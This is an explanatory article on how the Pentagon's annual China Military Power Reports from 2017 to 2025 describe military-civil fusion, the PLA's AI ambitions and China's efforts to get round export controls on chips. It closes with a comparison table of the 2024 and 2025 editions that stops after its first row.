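# The Pentagon's China Military Power Reports on military-civil fusion and Chinese military AI, 2017 to 2025

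## What are the China Military Power Reports, and how should they be read?

The China Military Power Report is an annual assessment of China's armed forces that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) submits to Congress. Its official title is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, followed by the year. It mainly covers the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and the strategy, money, industry and technology behind the PLA. Editions since 2017 also cover the PLA's use of artificial intelligence (AI) and military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and military sectors.

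The report carries weight because the Pentagon coordinates it with other US departments and agencies, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *DOD releases 2019 report on military and security developments in China* (2019), and presents it as the government's authoritative assessment.

The annual report is sometimes confused with *China Military Power*, a 2019 volume from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's military intelligence service. That volume belongs to a separate series, which also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

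### The legal mandate

The Pentagon must produce the report under section 1202 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999), one of the yearly laws that set defence policy and authorise military spending. The provision came from the House of Representatives, where Republicans inserted it out of frustration with shrinking defence budgets, according to The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*, a commentary on the 2024 edition. The Clinton administration, then working to bring China into the World Trade Organization, threatened to veto the bill. The report's first sponsors therefore had a stake in its message, which is a reason to compare it with outside evidence but doesn't prove any particular claim wrong.

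The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), came out on 22 June 2000. Congress had asked for a report on China's "current and future military strategy" and listed Chinese "grand strategy" among the topics to cover. Section 1246 of the fiscal 2010 defense authorization act broadened the subject to "military and security developments" and added contacts between the U.S. and Chinese armed forces.

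The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2017* (2017) quotes that amended mandate at the front. Congress asks for the current and probable future course of the PLA's technological development, how Chinese security and military strategy will probably develop, and which organisations and operational concepts will support that development over the next 20 years. The 2018 edition cites a newer amendment, section 1261 of the fiscal 2018 act, but quotes the same paragraph word for word.

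The original list of topics named neither fusion nor AI. The closest item covered China's efforts, including technology transfer and espionage, to obtain information, communication, space "and other advanced technologies". Some have since proposed more specific wording. *H.R. 5180* (2025), a U.S. House of Representatives bill of September 2025, would add biotechnology and "emerging technologies". *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group With Honor, proposes that the Pentagon also assess progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

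Legislators periodically try to move the mandate's end date. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), proposed by Representative Brad Finstad, would have changed it from 31 January 2027 to 31 January 2030. The Senate Armed Services Committee has since included an extension to 31 January 2032 in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. The bill was still before Congress in mid-October 2026, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's.

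Congress requires the report in both classified and unclassified form, but the public sees only the unclassified one. An outside reader therefore usually cannot tell whether the evidence for a public conclusion is in the classified version or is simply thin.

### Nine editions and their time lag

The year in each report's title is the year of publication, but most of the content concerns the year before. The 2018 edition has a heading "New in the report for 2017", which can mislead anyone who opens it in the middle.

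| Edition | Release date | Year mainly covered | Months from end of that year to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | On or after 15 May 2017 | 2016 | At least 4½ |
| 2018 | 16 August 2018 | 2017 | 7½ |
| 2019 | By 6 May 2019 | 2018 | About 4 |
| 2020 | 1 September 2020 | 2019 | 8 |
| 2021 | 3 November 2021 | 2020 | 10 |
| 2022 | 29 November 2022 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2023 | 19 October 2023 | 2022 | 9½ |
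| 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 2023 | 11½ |
| 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 2024 | Almost 12 |

For 2017, the table gives the day the Pentagon generated the document, as printed on its cover. For 2019, it gives the date of a news item that already called the edition "released recently". Sources differ by a day on the date of the 2021 edition, and the USC US-China Institute, which keeps a web collection of these reports, gives 2 November.

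The original law set a deadline of 1 March. All nine editions missed it, and the delay has grown. The Pentagon released the latest edition, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), on 23 December 2025. Its chapters on PLA capabilities and on how China used its forces both have "in 2024" in their titles, though the report covers a few events from early 2025, such as the National People's Congress in March. A year's delay may matter little for shipbuilding, but it matters a good deal for AI, because a model that was new in the period under review can be obsolete by the time Congress receives the report.

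No 2026 edition had appeared by 6 December 2026. The previous two came out on 18 and 23 December, so this is not yet a sign that anything has changed.

### Military-civil fusion and dual-use technology

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, a wedding photographer and an artillery spotter can fly the same model of camera drone. Military-civil fusion is a policy through which the Chinese state tries to move technology, people and resources in both directions between the civilian and military sectors, under a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping leads. A drone manufacturer might share its flight software with a military laboratory, and the laboratory's work on navigation might later improve the commercial drone. A dual-use product on sale in China is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the PLA has it or that fusion has worked.

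The Pentagon's term for military-civil fusion varies. The opening chapter of the 2018 edition describes Xi pushing "greater military-civilian collaboration", and the opening chapter of the 2025 edition refers to "military-civilian fusion". Searching the PDFs only for "military-civil fusion" will miss both passages.

### Estimates, sources and what a sentence claims

Much of what the Pentagon writes about the PLA is inference, which its analysts mark with estimative words that show how confident they are. "Almost certainly" expresses more confidence than "probably" or "likely", while "could" and "may" mean only that something is possible.

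These words can shift within a single edition. China began building a military base in Djibouti in 2016. In the executive summary of the 2017 edition, the Pentagon wrote that the base "could be complete within the next year", but in the first chapter it forecast more firmly that China "probably will complete it" in that time. The firmer forecast was correct, as China opened the base in August 2017. This example shows why a reader should quote the chapter as well as the summary, although one correct forecast does not establish a track record.

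Sentences without an estimative word need the most care, because they can contain an inference that is easy to overlook. In the executive summary of the 2025 edition, the Pentagon lists goals that the PLA must be able to meet by 2027, among them "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. It then says that China "expects to be able to fight and win" a war over the island by the end of that year. This restates a goal as an expectation, but an army's commanders can doubt that it will be ready by the date they were ordered to meet. Flat sentences like this are also the ones that reach the public. The headline of Noury's (2025) news story, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, comes from another such sentence in the same summary.

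The reports identify some Chinese sources precisely and others vaguely or not at all, and a quotation with a named speaker and occasion deserves more weight than an unattributed phrase. For its account of PLA doctrine, the 2017 edition cites the 2015 version of *Science of Strategy*, a book from the PLA's National Defense University, but elsewhere it refers only to "official Chinese media". The executive summary of the 2025 edition quotes "strong enemy" and "national total war" as Chinese terms without giving a document, speaker or date. Later, the same edition quotes Premier Li Qiang's speech at the National People's Congress in March 2025, which readers can look up.

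The Pentagon put the cost of the 2018 edition at about $108,000, of which $95,000 was labour. That sum would pay for drafting and coordination, so the report presumably draws on existing analysis.

The most useful question to ask of a passage on fusion or AI is whether it describes an aim, an institution or a capability that the PLA has fielded. In July 2024, for example, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution that, by the Pentagon's account, sought to spur fusion through reforms to defence science and industry but gave no details or timeline. That passage describes an aim, and is evidence of little beyond what the party wanted at the time.

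Institutions are easier to verify, but their existence does not show that they work. In April 2016 Xi visited the PLA's new Joint Operations Command Center and took the title of its commander-in-chief. The Pentagon called the title "a largely symbolic gesture".

Aims and working facilities often appear close together. Andrew Erickson, a scholar of the Chinese military at the US Naval War College, lists highlights of the latest edition in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). ("Department of War" is the administration's new name for the Defense Department.) He notes that the facility at Ream in Cambodia is now operational, and he also lists the Chinese navy's aim of having nine aircraft carriers by 2035, most of which are still only planned.

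Passages on AI should be read the same way. The PLA's term "intelligentized warfare" describes a goal, which is to fight future wars with AI throughout the force. The 2025 summary's statement that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI is about research and development, so further evidence would be needed to show that any unit uses the results.

### When a passage disappears

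A subject can disappear from one edition to the next without any change in the Pentagon's view of it, because the format of the series also changes. Each edition up to 2018 opened with a chapter of annual updates, which the Pentagon dropped in 2019. The special topics at the back also rotate. The 2018 edition had five, including one on Xi's strategy for innovation and the growing influence of commercial technology on the PLA. The 2024 edition had three, on corruption, political training and Chinese ideas of national power.

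The largest change came in 2025. Erickson observes that the Pentagon now concentrates on new developments "rather than rehashing previous years's analysis or providing general background". The 2025 edition is accordingly much shorter. Its first appendix begins on page 69, compared with page 185 in the 2023 edition. It may omit an earlier definition or description of an institution simply because the material was not new. Arguing that the Pentagon has changed its judgement requires a passage that revises or contradicts the earlier judgement.

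Changes in tone need similar caution, especially in the opening pages, where the Pentagon sets out the policy of the administration in office. The 2018 edition pointed to a "growing trend of military competition", while the preface to the 2025 edition said that relations with China "are stronger than they have been in many years". Donald Trump was president both times. The second statement reflects a different diplomatic line toward Beijing, and the executive summary that follows it still warns of a "historic military buildup".

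Page references to the 2025 edition also need care, because six pages with Roman numerals come before page 1. Erickson cites page 22 for the sentence about aircraft carriers, but the section on nuclear forces begins on the page numbered 22. Erickson seems to count from the first page of the file, which would put the sentence on printed page 16. Citing the chapter and heading is safer.

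## What do the reports say about military-civil fusion and the commission that directs it?

In 2017 the Pentagon described military-civil fusion as one of several ways for the PLA to obtain civilian technology. By 2020 it described fusion as a strategy for organising much of the Chinese state. The policy itself changed less than this suggests. The Pentagon says the Communist Party had made fusion a national-level strategy by 2015, and several later shifts in the reports' descriptions are changes in translation or emphasis.

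### From "integration" to "fusion"

In its 2017 report, the Department of Defense listed "civil-military integration" among the PLA's sources of dual-use technology, along with domestic defence investment and know-how from abroad. China's arms industry was then an estimated one to two generations behind its main competitors. The Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the PLA, wanted to revive defence research by working with the market sector. The Pentagon reported that in 2016 the CMC had stressed civil-military integration, which partly meant drawing on dual-use "technologies, policies, and organizations for military benefit".

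The Department of Defense reprinted most of that passage in the 2018 edition, but this time wrote that the CMC had stressed "military-civilian fusion" in 2016. Both editions describe the same event, so only the English term had changed.

The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2019* (2019) uses the older term again. Its section on the policy is titled "Civil-Military Integration" and gives "military-civil fusion" only as another name for it.

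The 2020 report says that China began to replace "integration" with "fusion" around the time of its five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. Party officials announced in 2007 that the change was more than cosmetic. The Pentagon did not make "military-civil fusion" its standard term until 2020, about 13 years later.

| Edition | Main term for the policy | English name for the commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Civil-military integration | None (the party founded it after the year covered) |
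| 2018 | Military-civil fusion or military-civilian fusion | Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development |
| 2019 | Civil-military integration | Central committee for CMI development |
| 2020 | Military-Civil Fusion Development Strategy | Central Commission for Military Civilian Fusion Development |

"CMI" in the third row stands for civil-military integration. The three English names refer to the same body.

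### The 2018 special topic on innovation

The 2018 edition includes a special topic on Xi's "innovation-driven development strategy", a plan to make China the world's leading scientific power by 2050. The Department of Defense explained that civilian research matters to its view of the PLA because advances in dual-use technology increasingly come from the commercial sector. It reasoned that if China trains many scientists and engineers in those fields, their work will be "relevant to China's military power in coming decades".

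The strategy has four milestones. China wanted to rank with other innovative countries by 2020 and to depend less on foreign technology by 2025. The 2025 goal came from Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten sectors, including robotics, aerospace, railways and farm machinery. For 2030, the government planned large projects in fields such as AI, quantum computing and aircraft engines. China aims for global leadership by 2050.

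In early 2017 the science ministry and the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission announced a guide to five years of work on military-civil fusion in science and technology. That October, Xi told the party's 19th Congress that fusion and innovation were both key to a strong military and a modern economy.

The special topic is better evidence of China's ambitions than of its weapons. Most of its military examples are possibilities, such as industrial robots that are "potentially useful" for making weapons and new materials that "could contribute" to better ones. The Pentagon named no commercial product that the PLA had adopted because of the strategy. Since the ten priority sectors include farm machinery, a sector's place on the list is weak evidence that the PLA will use its products.

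### The broader account of 2020

The 2019 edition used the older and narrower term, but the policy it described was already broad. The US Department of Defense wrote that China was aligning civilian and defence technology for "greater efficiency, innovation, and growth", and that the policy also covered education, personnel, investment, infrastructure and logistics. China offered civilian firms tax incentives and subsidies to enter the defence market, and set up a website where they could bid for contracts. The Pentagon blamed slow progress on weak coordination at the top, corruption, and officials who did not understand how to carry out the policy.

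The Department of Defense's 2020 report spent six pages on military-civil fusion and described a more ambitious purpose for it than earlier reports had. It said China wants to "fuse" its economic and social development with its security strategy to build an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which would serve the party's goal of national rejuvenation by 2049. Dual-use technology and reform of the arms industry are part of this, but the "broader purpose is to strengthen all of China's instruments of national power". The Pentagon highlighted this point in its announcement of the report, which listed the strategy's "broader purposes" among the subjects covered.

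This was mainly a change in the Pentagon's analysis. Both editions say that China decided in 2015 to make fusion a national strategy, and the 2020 edition's history of the strategy mentions no 2019 decision that expanded it.

The Pentagon divided the strategy into six overlapping efforts, which China calls "systems".

| Effort | Aim | An example from the 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Defence science, technology and industry | Bring private firms into defence supply chains and move mature technology in both directions | Made in China 2025 and its targets for self-sufficiency |
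| Technology innovation | Join civilian and military research, including basic research | A national AI project |
| Resource sharing | Build military requirements into ports, airports, railways and networks | Land reclamation and military construction in the South China Sea |
| Talent | Train and exchange experts across both sectors, and recruit them abroad | Reforms at military academies and national universities |
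| Support for the PLA | Hand non-military services to civilian providers and modernise logistics | Links between the PLA's logistics force and civilian delivery companies |
| Mobilisation | Make the country's resources available in war, emergencies and international competition | Joining the state's emergency management to defence mobilisation |

Under the support effort, the PLA would pay outside providers for food, housing and health care that it used to supply itself. Resource sharing may matter more in a war, because a port built to military standards can take military cargo when the PLA needs it. The Pentagon judged that this effort arguably reaches furthest into local government, since military requirements affect construction down to the township level. Mobilisation ties the other efforts together. The Pentagon wrote that, in the party's view, China's growing strength is useful only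 to the extent that the state can mobilise it.

The reports' examples are weaker evidence than their descriptions. The Pentagon called Made in China 2025 "MCF-influenced" and wrote that fusion planning had "likely" influenced many talent programmes, but did not explain the basis for either judgement. China's construction in the South China Sea did bring together government bodies, the PLA, law enforcement and commercial companies. But because it was already under way in 2016, before the party set up the fusion commission, it shows that such cooperation happens without showing that the commission caused it.

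The 2020 report's most important statement for foreign companies is that "there is not a clear line between the PRC's civilian and military economies". The Pentagon concluded that companies which do not want to help the PLA must spend more on checking their Chinese partners. The warning is fair, because a civilian customer may pass a product on to the PLA. But the same pages describe organisational barriers that the party was still trying to remove, so the two economies had not yet merged, and the statement does not mean that every Chinese company works for the PLA.

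### Who carries it out

China's most powerful bodies manage the strategy: the party's Politburo, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the CMC. Among the State Council's agencies, the Pentagon singled out the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency. The ministries of education, industry and foreign affairs also have roles. On the military side, the Pentagon listed CMC departments, operational units and PLA universities.

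Participants outside government include civilian universities, among them seven known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense". The ten large state-owned arms companies still supply the PLA with its weapons, and other state firms, such as the shipping company COSCO, also take part. Much of the practical work is local, and many projects are partnerships between a province or city and the PLA's regional offices.

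The list shows how many organisations take part, but the Pentagon did not describe what any partnership had produced. It gave more detail about one arrangement in the 2018 edition, reporting that China's national science foundation and the CMC's Science and Technology Commission signed a five-year agreement in August 2016 to cooperate on basic research for defence. It did not report any results from that agreement.

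### The commission

The party founded the commission in January 2017. In the 2018 edition, the first to cover that year, the Department of Defense described the commission in one sentence, saying its job was to speed up cooperation between soldiers and civilians and to reach a "beneficial arrangement for both parties".

The 2019 edition has the most information about what the commission had done. It reports that the commission had issued guidance on contracting defence work out to the public, along with regulations to align technical standards, so that military and civilian partners could work on the same projects. The commission also planned provincial "demonstration zones", where participants would try out ways around bureaucratic obstacles. Xi chaired the commission's third meeting in 2018 and called for more focused reform of weapons procurement and for breakthroughs that same year.

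In its 2020 report, the Pentagon described the commission's rank in more detail than its actions. Xi chairs the commission, and the other members listed included Li Keqiang, then premier, several other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, both vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission and 12 leaders of ministerial rank. The commission is supposed to improve the "top-level design" of fusion and remove obstacles to it. The Pentagon inferred from the commission's creation that the party attaches great importance to fusion. That inference is reasonable, since a body with these members can overrule almost any ministry that refuses to cooperate.

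These three accounts omit the commission's budget, staff numbers, meeting schedule and full membership, as well as who runs it from day to day. The Pentagon does publish such details about other party bodies, including the probable head of the office that handles daily work for the National Security Commission, which Xi also leads (US Department of Defense, 2021). The 2020 section on fusion also gives no update on the demonstration zones or the breakthroughs that Xi wanted in 2018.

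### The integrated national strategic system

In 2020 the Pentagon presented fusion as a means of building the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". By 2025 it described fusion as "subsumed" within that system. The two ideas had been linked from the start, so the change may not be the demotion it appears to be. According to the 2020 edition, the party made fusion a national strategy in 2015 to serve as a "bridge" between development and security, and the commission's stated objective was to build China's "national strategic system and capabilities".

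The 2021 edition kept both the purpose and the six efforts. In the executive summary of the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense wrote that China fuses its security and development strategies "into" the integrated system, whereas in 2020 it had written that China fuses them to "build" one. The 2023 summary also omits the six efforts and adds that since early 2022 the party "appears to have been deemphasizing" the term military-civil fusion in public and using the name of the integrated system instead.

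So part of the change took place in China, if the Pentagon is right about the party's vocabulary. Its claim is tentative and concerns only what the party says in public. The same summary describes fusion in the present tense, and the Pentagon did not conclude that China had given up the policy.

Made in China 2025 offers a precedent. After the plan alarmed foreign governments, Chinese media were ordered in June 2018 to play down the name. The Department of Defense found in 2020 that China had "largely continued implementing the policies" behind it. The party may have retired the term "military-civil fusion" because it too alarmed foreign governments, though the 2023 summary does not give a motive. On this evidence, the policy probably continued after the public label changed, so counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese documents after 2021 would be a poor way to measure how much fusion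 is going on.

### The July 2024 resolution, espionage and state-owned firms

The Central Committee's resolution of July 2024 supports this reading, because the Pentagon's 2025 report still described one of the resolution's three parts as a push for fusion. The report did not quote the Chinese text, so readers cannot tell from it which term the party used. Another part of the resolution concerned corruption, including collusion between the private and public sectors. The Pentagon had also reported corruption as an obstacle in 2019, and closer ties between officials and private suppliers can create more opportunities for it.

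The remaining part dealt with mobilisation, the militia, and border and coastal defence, and sought to strengthen support among civilians, local governments and the PLA. In 2020 the Pentagon counted mobilisation as one of the six efforts within fusion, but in 2025 it listed the two separately, so "fusion" has a narrower meaning in this passage than it did five years earlier.

The Pentagon came to link espionage more closely to fusion. The 2020 summary treats the two as separate ways of supporting military modernisation, but in 2025 the Pentagon judged that espionage is "probably" central to fusion. A theft is evidence of fusion only if the stolen technology then moves between the civilian and military sectors.

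A case in the 2018 edition shows how hard it is to establish whether China has gained a military advantage from civil technology. In January 2017, a consultant to a Chinese nuclear power company pleaded guilty in a US court to taking part in the unauthorised production of nuclear material abroad. The report notes that civil nuclear technology was part of China's fusion effort, but says it was "unclear whether any military advantage was obtained".

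The Pentagon's 2018 report listed talent recruitment under the acquisition of foreign technology, as a way to attract foreign experts who could fill gaps in Chinese knowledge. The 2020 report placed China's hundreds of recruitment plans within the part of military-civil fusion that deals with talent, and the 2025 report again connected recruitment with fusion. A scientist who takes a post in China through one of these plans may still do purely civilian work.

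The Pentagon also observed in the 2025 edition that state-owned firms dominate China's defence sector and have little incentive to become more efficient. Fusion was supposed to change this. In 2020 the Pentagon had described an industry in which one or two state-owned firms dominate an entire sector, and had listed more competition among the aims of the first of the six efforts. If the 2025 remark is right, that aim was still largely unmet eight years after the party founded the commission.

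## What do the reports say the Chinese military wants from AI, and how far it has got?

The Pentagon says the PLA wants to use AI at every level of its forces, above all to find weak points in the US military and strike them quickly. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports all describe much the same aim. They contain less evidence of what the PLA could do with AI by the end of 2024, and most of it concerns research, trials and products on display.

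### From "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare

After watching US forces in the Gulf War, the CMC told the PLA in 1993 to prepare for local wars under "high-tech conditions". It changed the wording to "informationized conditions" in 2004 and to "informatized local wars" in 2014, according to the Department of Defense's 2024 edition.

An informatized force links its units, sensors and weapons with information technology so it can collect, send and use information from the ground to space. In intelligentized warfare, AI would also interpret much of that information and help decide what to do with it. For example, if a satellite photographs a ship, an informatized force can quickly send the picture to a commander and a missile unit. An intelligentized force would also have software that recognises the ship, ranks it among other targets and suggests which unit should fire.

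The Pentagon's definition of intelligentized warfare has varied a little. The 2023 summary defines it as making wider use of AI and similar technology "at every level of warfare". The 2024 edition adds quantum computing and big data. The 2025 edition says China expects the next revolution in military affairs when armed forces "fully integrate" such technologies. An army with AI in a few of its systems would not meet that standard.

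The PLA is still working on the earlier stage too. The 2024 edition describes it issuing an Integrated Command Platform to units at several levels so that the services can communicate and share intelligence. AI depends on this work because software can only analyse the data it receives.

### The goals for 2027 and 2030

China published its national AI plan in July 2017, too late for that year's edition. The 2018 edition listed AI among the large state projects planned for 2030. The Department of Defense later described China's targets as overtaking the West in AI research and development by 2025 and leading the world in AI by 2030. These are national targets, and China could meet them even if the PLA had fielded little AI.

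The CMC set the PLA's goal for 2027 at an internal meeting in late 2019. The party made it public in October 2020, a month after the 2020 edition came out, so the 2021 edition was the first that could report it. The publicly stated goal is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". It covers three generations of technology at once, the first being mechanization, which means equipping troops with vehicles and modern machinery.

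The wording of the 2027 goal sets no level of AI for the PLA to reach, and China has not published the main requirements behind it, according to the 2025 edition. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge at the end of 2027 whether the PLA has met the AI part. The Pentagon is interested in the date mainly because of Taiwan. Its 2023 summary said the milestone, "if realized", could make the PLA a more credible tool for unification.

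The Pentagon reported in its 2024 edition that the PLA expects to have various capabilities for "algorithmic warfare" and "network-centric warfare" in service by 2030. It did not define "algorithmic warfare" in that passage or name a Chinese document as its source. It added that these capabilities would operate "at different levels of human-machine integration", which could cover both a target-recognition tool that leaves most decisions to people and a drone that picks its own targets. The Pentagon did not repeat the forecast in its 2025 account of military AI, though this may be only because that edition had a shorter format.

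### What the PLA wants AI to do

AI is central to what the PLA calls its "core operational concept", Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which Chinese military writers began to discuss in 2021. The PLA would first gather data through a single network of sensors, communications and command posts. AI and big-data analysis would then find key weaknesses in how US forces operate, and commanders would combine units from several services to strike those weaknesses with precision weapons. The idea follows from the PLA's view, described in the 2024 edition, that modern war is a contest between opposing systems. On this view, a force can win by disabling the links its enemy depends on, without destroying all its ships and battalions.

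The Department of Defense listed five military uses of AI that China invested in during 2024. The examples below come from the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Use | Example | Year | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned systems | Type 59 tanks without crews | From 2018 | Trials |
| Intelligence collection and analysis | Automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites | 2024 | Investment and some fielding |
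| Decision support | AI for wargames | 2024 | "Almost certainly" in development |
| Cyber operations | AI to help hackers study a network before attacking it | 2024 | In use by state-affiliated hackers |
| Information campaigns | A deepfake meant to mislead the US public | 2020 | Reported use by parts of the PLA |

The first two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Pentagon did not say how much AI either one involved. A person may steer an uncrewed tank by remote control, and a satellite can track objects automatically with older software.

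The 2024 edition mentions other uses, such as predicting when equipment will need repair and managing supplies. The PLA also plans to use machine learning in missile sensors, which the Pentagon said "may" make the missiles more accurate.

### Command and intelligence

In the 2024 edition, the Pentagon wrote only of the PLA's "aspirations" to build AI into its future command systems, mainly to process reconnaissance data, recognise targets automatically and help commanders make decisions. It said the PLA had begun to use big-data analysis to combine information from different sources into one current picture of the battlefield.

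Wargames are a natural place to start using military AI, because a bad recommendation in a simulation doesn't get anyone killed. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, has recommended using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, for wargames and training. The 2025 edition describes a planning process in which staff officers would run a wargame to show their commander the likely results of different courses of action, and the commander would adjust the plan.

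The PLA may want such help partly because of weaknesses among its commanders. According to the 2024 edition, Chinese military media complain of the "Five Incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Software that proposes decisions might compensate for some of this, but a commander who cannot judge a situation would also struggle to notice when the software is wrong.

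AI also cannot remove every delay. The Department of Defense judged that in a missile and air campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would probably struggle to assess damage in time to recommend further strikes, because doing so requires complex coordination. Image-recognition software could examine images of the damage faster, but the organisations involved would still have to share them and agree on the next target.

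### Unmanned systems and the Zhuhai airshow

The Pentagon's most detailed judgement of Chinese military AI concerns the November 2024 Zhuhai airshow, where Chinese arms makers displayed new products. These included a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control "loyal wingmen" (drones that accompany a crewed aircraft), truck-mounted drone launchers, and aircraft built to release swarms of drones that coordinate their movements.

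The Department of Defense wrote that the AI features China advertised were either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or modest abilities for narrow tasks. It put the loyal wingmen's AI and the more advanced swarming manoeuvres in the first group. China also advertised unmanned systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate, but people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, fly the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions.

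An airshow is an imperfect guide to what an army has, because manufacturers may exaggerate to attract customers and the PLA may keep its best systems hidden. The Pentagon also stated that by 2024 China's defence industry was "delivering" AI capabilities to the PLA as well as researching them. This claim goes further than what the Pentagon saw at Zhuhai, but the Pentagon did not name a unit that had received the capabilities.

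In October 2024, a drone unit of the PLA's Rocket Force provided surveillance during Joint Sword-2024B, a large exercise around Taiwan. It was the first time such a unit had done so in an exercise aimed at the island. The Pentagon did not say that these drones used AI. It reported that the PLA was studying how both sides in the Ukraine war use AI and unmanned systems, and that Chinese training increasingly includes these technologies.

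China has accepted one limit on autonomy in principle, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did so while resisting wider talks on reducing nuclear risks.

### Cyber operations and information campaigns

The evidence of actual use is stronger for hacking and propaganda, where people can use commercial AI tools with little modification. As of 2024, Chinese state-affiliated hackers had used AI to research networks, refine the commands they ran and support social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). "State-affiliated" covers more than the PLA, so this doesn't show which of the hackers were soldiers.

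In 2011, before today's AI, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed imitating the voices of foreign political and military leaders to mislead an enemy. The 2024 edition places this work within "cognitive domain operations", the PLA's term for combining psychological warfare and cyber operations to change how people think and act. By 2023, PLA publications were arguing that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could produce material for these operations more efficiently. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the foreign languages and cultural knowledge to write convincing content. This use is believable because chatbots already write fluently in many languages.

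In August 2024, a network of fake social media accounts known as Spamouflage tried to spread a deepfake showing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. The Department of Defense linked Spamouflage to China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, so the case provides evidence about the Chinese state's propaganda but little evidence about the PLA's.

### Language models and the channels of fusion

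The Pentagon's 2025 report said that Chinese companies and universities made progress on language models in 2024, including "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It said this progress "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading US models, but gave no test scores or estimate of the remaining gap. It said such models are useful for writing code in cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers and tailoring propaganda to an audience. Any army could use the models in these ways, and the passage does not describe a PLA unit doing so.

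The comparison with US models is now two years old. By December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones, but they led among models that anyone can download with their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The leaders include the Kimi models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

Military-civil fusion is meant to carry this civilian progress into the PLA. The Department of Defense listed the main channels for AI as conferences, research funding programmes, industry associations, key state laboratories and industrial parks. The 2024 edition adds AI competitions, joint military and civilian research centres, and public purchasing platforms, through which the PLA and other defence bodies can find civilian suppliers. These efforts have covered unmanned vehicles, image recognition and decision support.

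The Pentagon said the channels give the PLA an "opportunity" to put recent commercial breakthroughs into military systems, but it did not trace any particular model from a company through one of these channels to a military unit. PLA laboratories can also get commercial AI outside military-civil fusion by downloading models with public weights, with no need for a conference or the developer's cooperation. A PLA project that uses a Chinese company's model is therefore not in itself evidence that the company works with the PLA.

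### The chip constraint and five workarounds

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs. The United States restricts exports of the best ones to China. The Department of Defense wrote that in 2024 China's AI sector "remained constrained" by its limited access to them, and listed at least five ways China was trying to overcome this.

| Workaround | The Pentagon's example |
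|---|---|
| Get more out of weaker chips | In mid-2024, researchers at the AI company DeepSeek described hardware and software changes that they said made their Nvidia A100 cluster much more efficient |
| Stockpile before new controls | DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, built up about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs; Huawei stored about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory |
| Buy through shell companies and intermediaries | Huawei obtained about two million Ascend 910B logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC |
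| Make more chips at home | Chinese companies aim to supply 70% of the semiconductor value chain that China's demand requires by 2028 |
| Acquire foreign talent and designs, legally or illegally | None given |

The 50,000 GPUs were "of various types", so they were not all equally powerful, and they belonged to a commercial group rather than the PLA.

Huawei's two million dies differ from smuggled Nvidia chips. A logic die is the part of a chip that does the calculating, and a manufacturer must still package it with memory to make a finished accelerator, which is one reason Huawei's memory stockpile matters. Huawei designed the Ascend 910B itself but relied on a foreign factory to make the dies, whereas a company that smuggles in Nvidia's chips relies on a foreign design as well.

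The 70% goal comes from Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who has an interest in sounding confident. It also concerns semiconductors in general, so China could come close to it by making many older chips for cars and appliances while still falling short on the advanced accelerators that AI companies want most.

The 2024 edition contains a possible example for the last row. In March 2024, US authorities arrested a Chinese national who worked for Google in California, on suspicion of stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to companies in China. The Department of Defense did not say whether the secrets concerned chips.

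China is also spending heavily on longer-term solutions. In May 2024 it put $47.5 billion into the third phase of its national semiconductor fund. According to the 2025 edition, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics made key advances that year on a tiny laser for a photonic chip, which uses light to process information. Older chip factories could make the laser, which would help China because it cannot buy the newest equipment. But the laser was still in development, and the Pentagon noted that China must overcome manufacturing limits before it can mass-produce such technologies.

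The Pentagon treats advanced chips as the "implied foundation" of an intelligentized force. China's shortage of them probably affects some military uses much more than others. Training a large language model takes thousands of accelerators, while a drone can recognise vehicles using a small program that runs on a modest chip. Export controls may therefore slow the PLA's most ambitious plans for AI in command but do little to stop simple autonomy in cheap weapons.

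### What changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions

| | 2024 edition (through early 2024) | 2025 edition (mainly 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim attributed to China | World leadership in AI and "algorithmic warfare" by 2030 | AI fully integrated into the joint force, and technologies that bring surprise and decisive victory |
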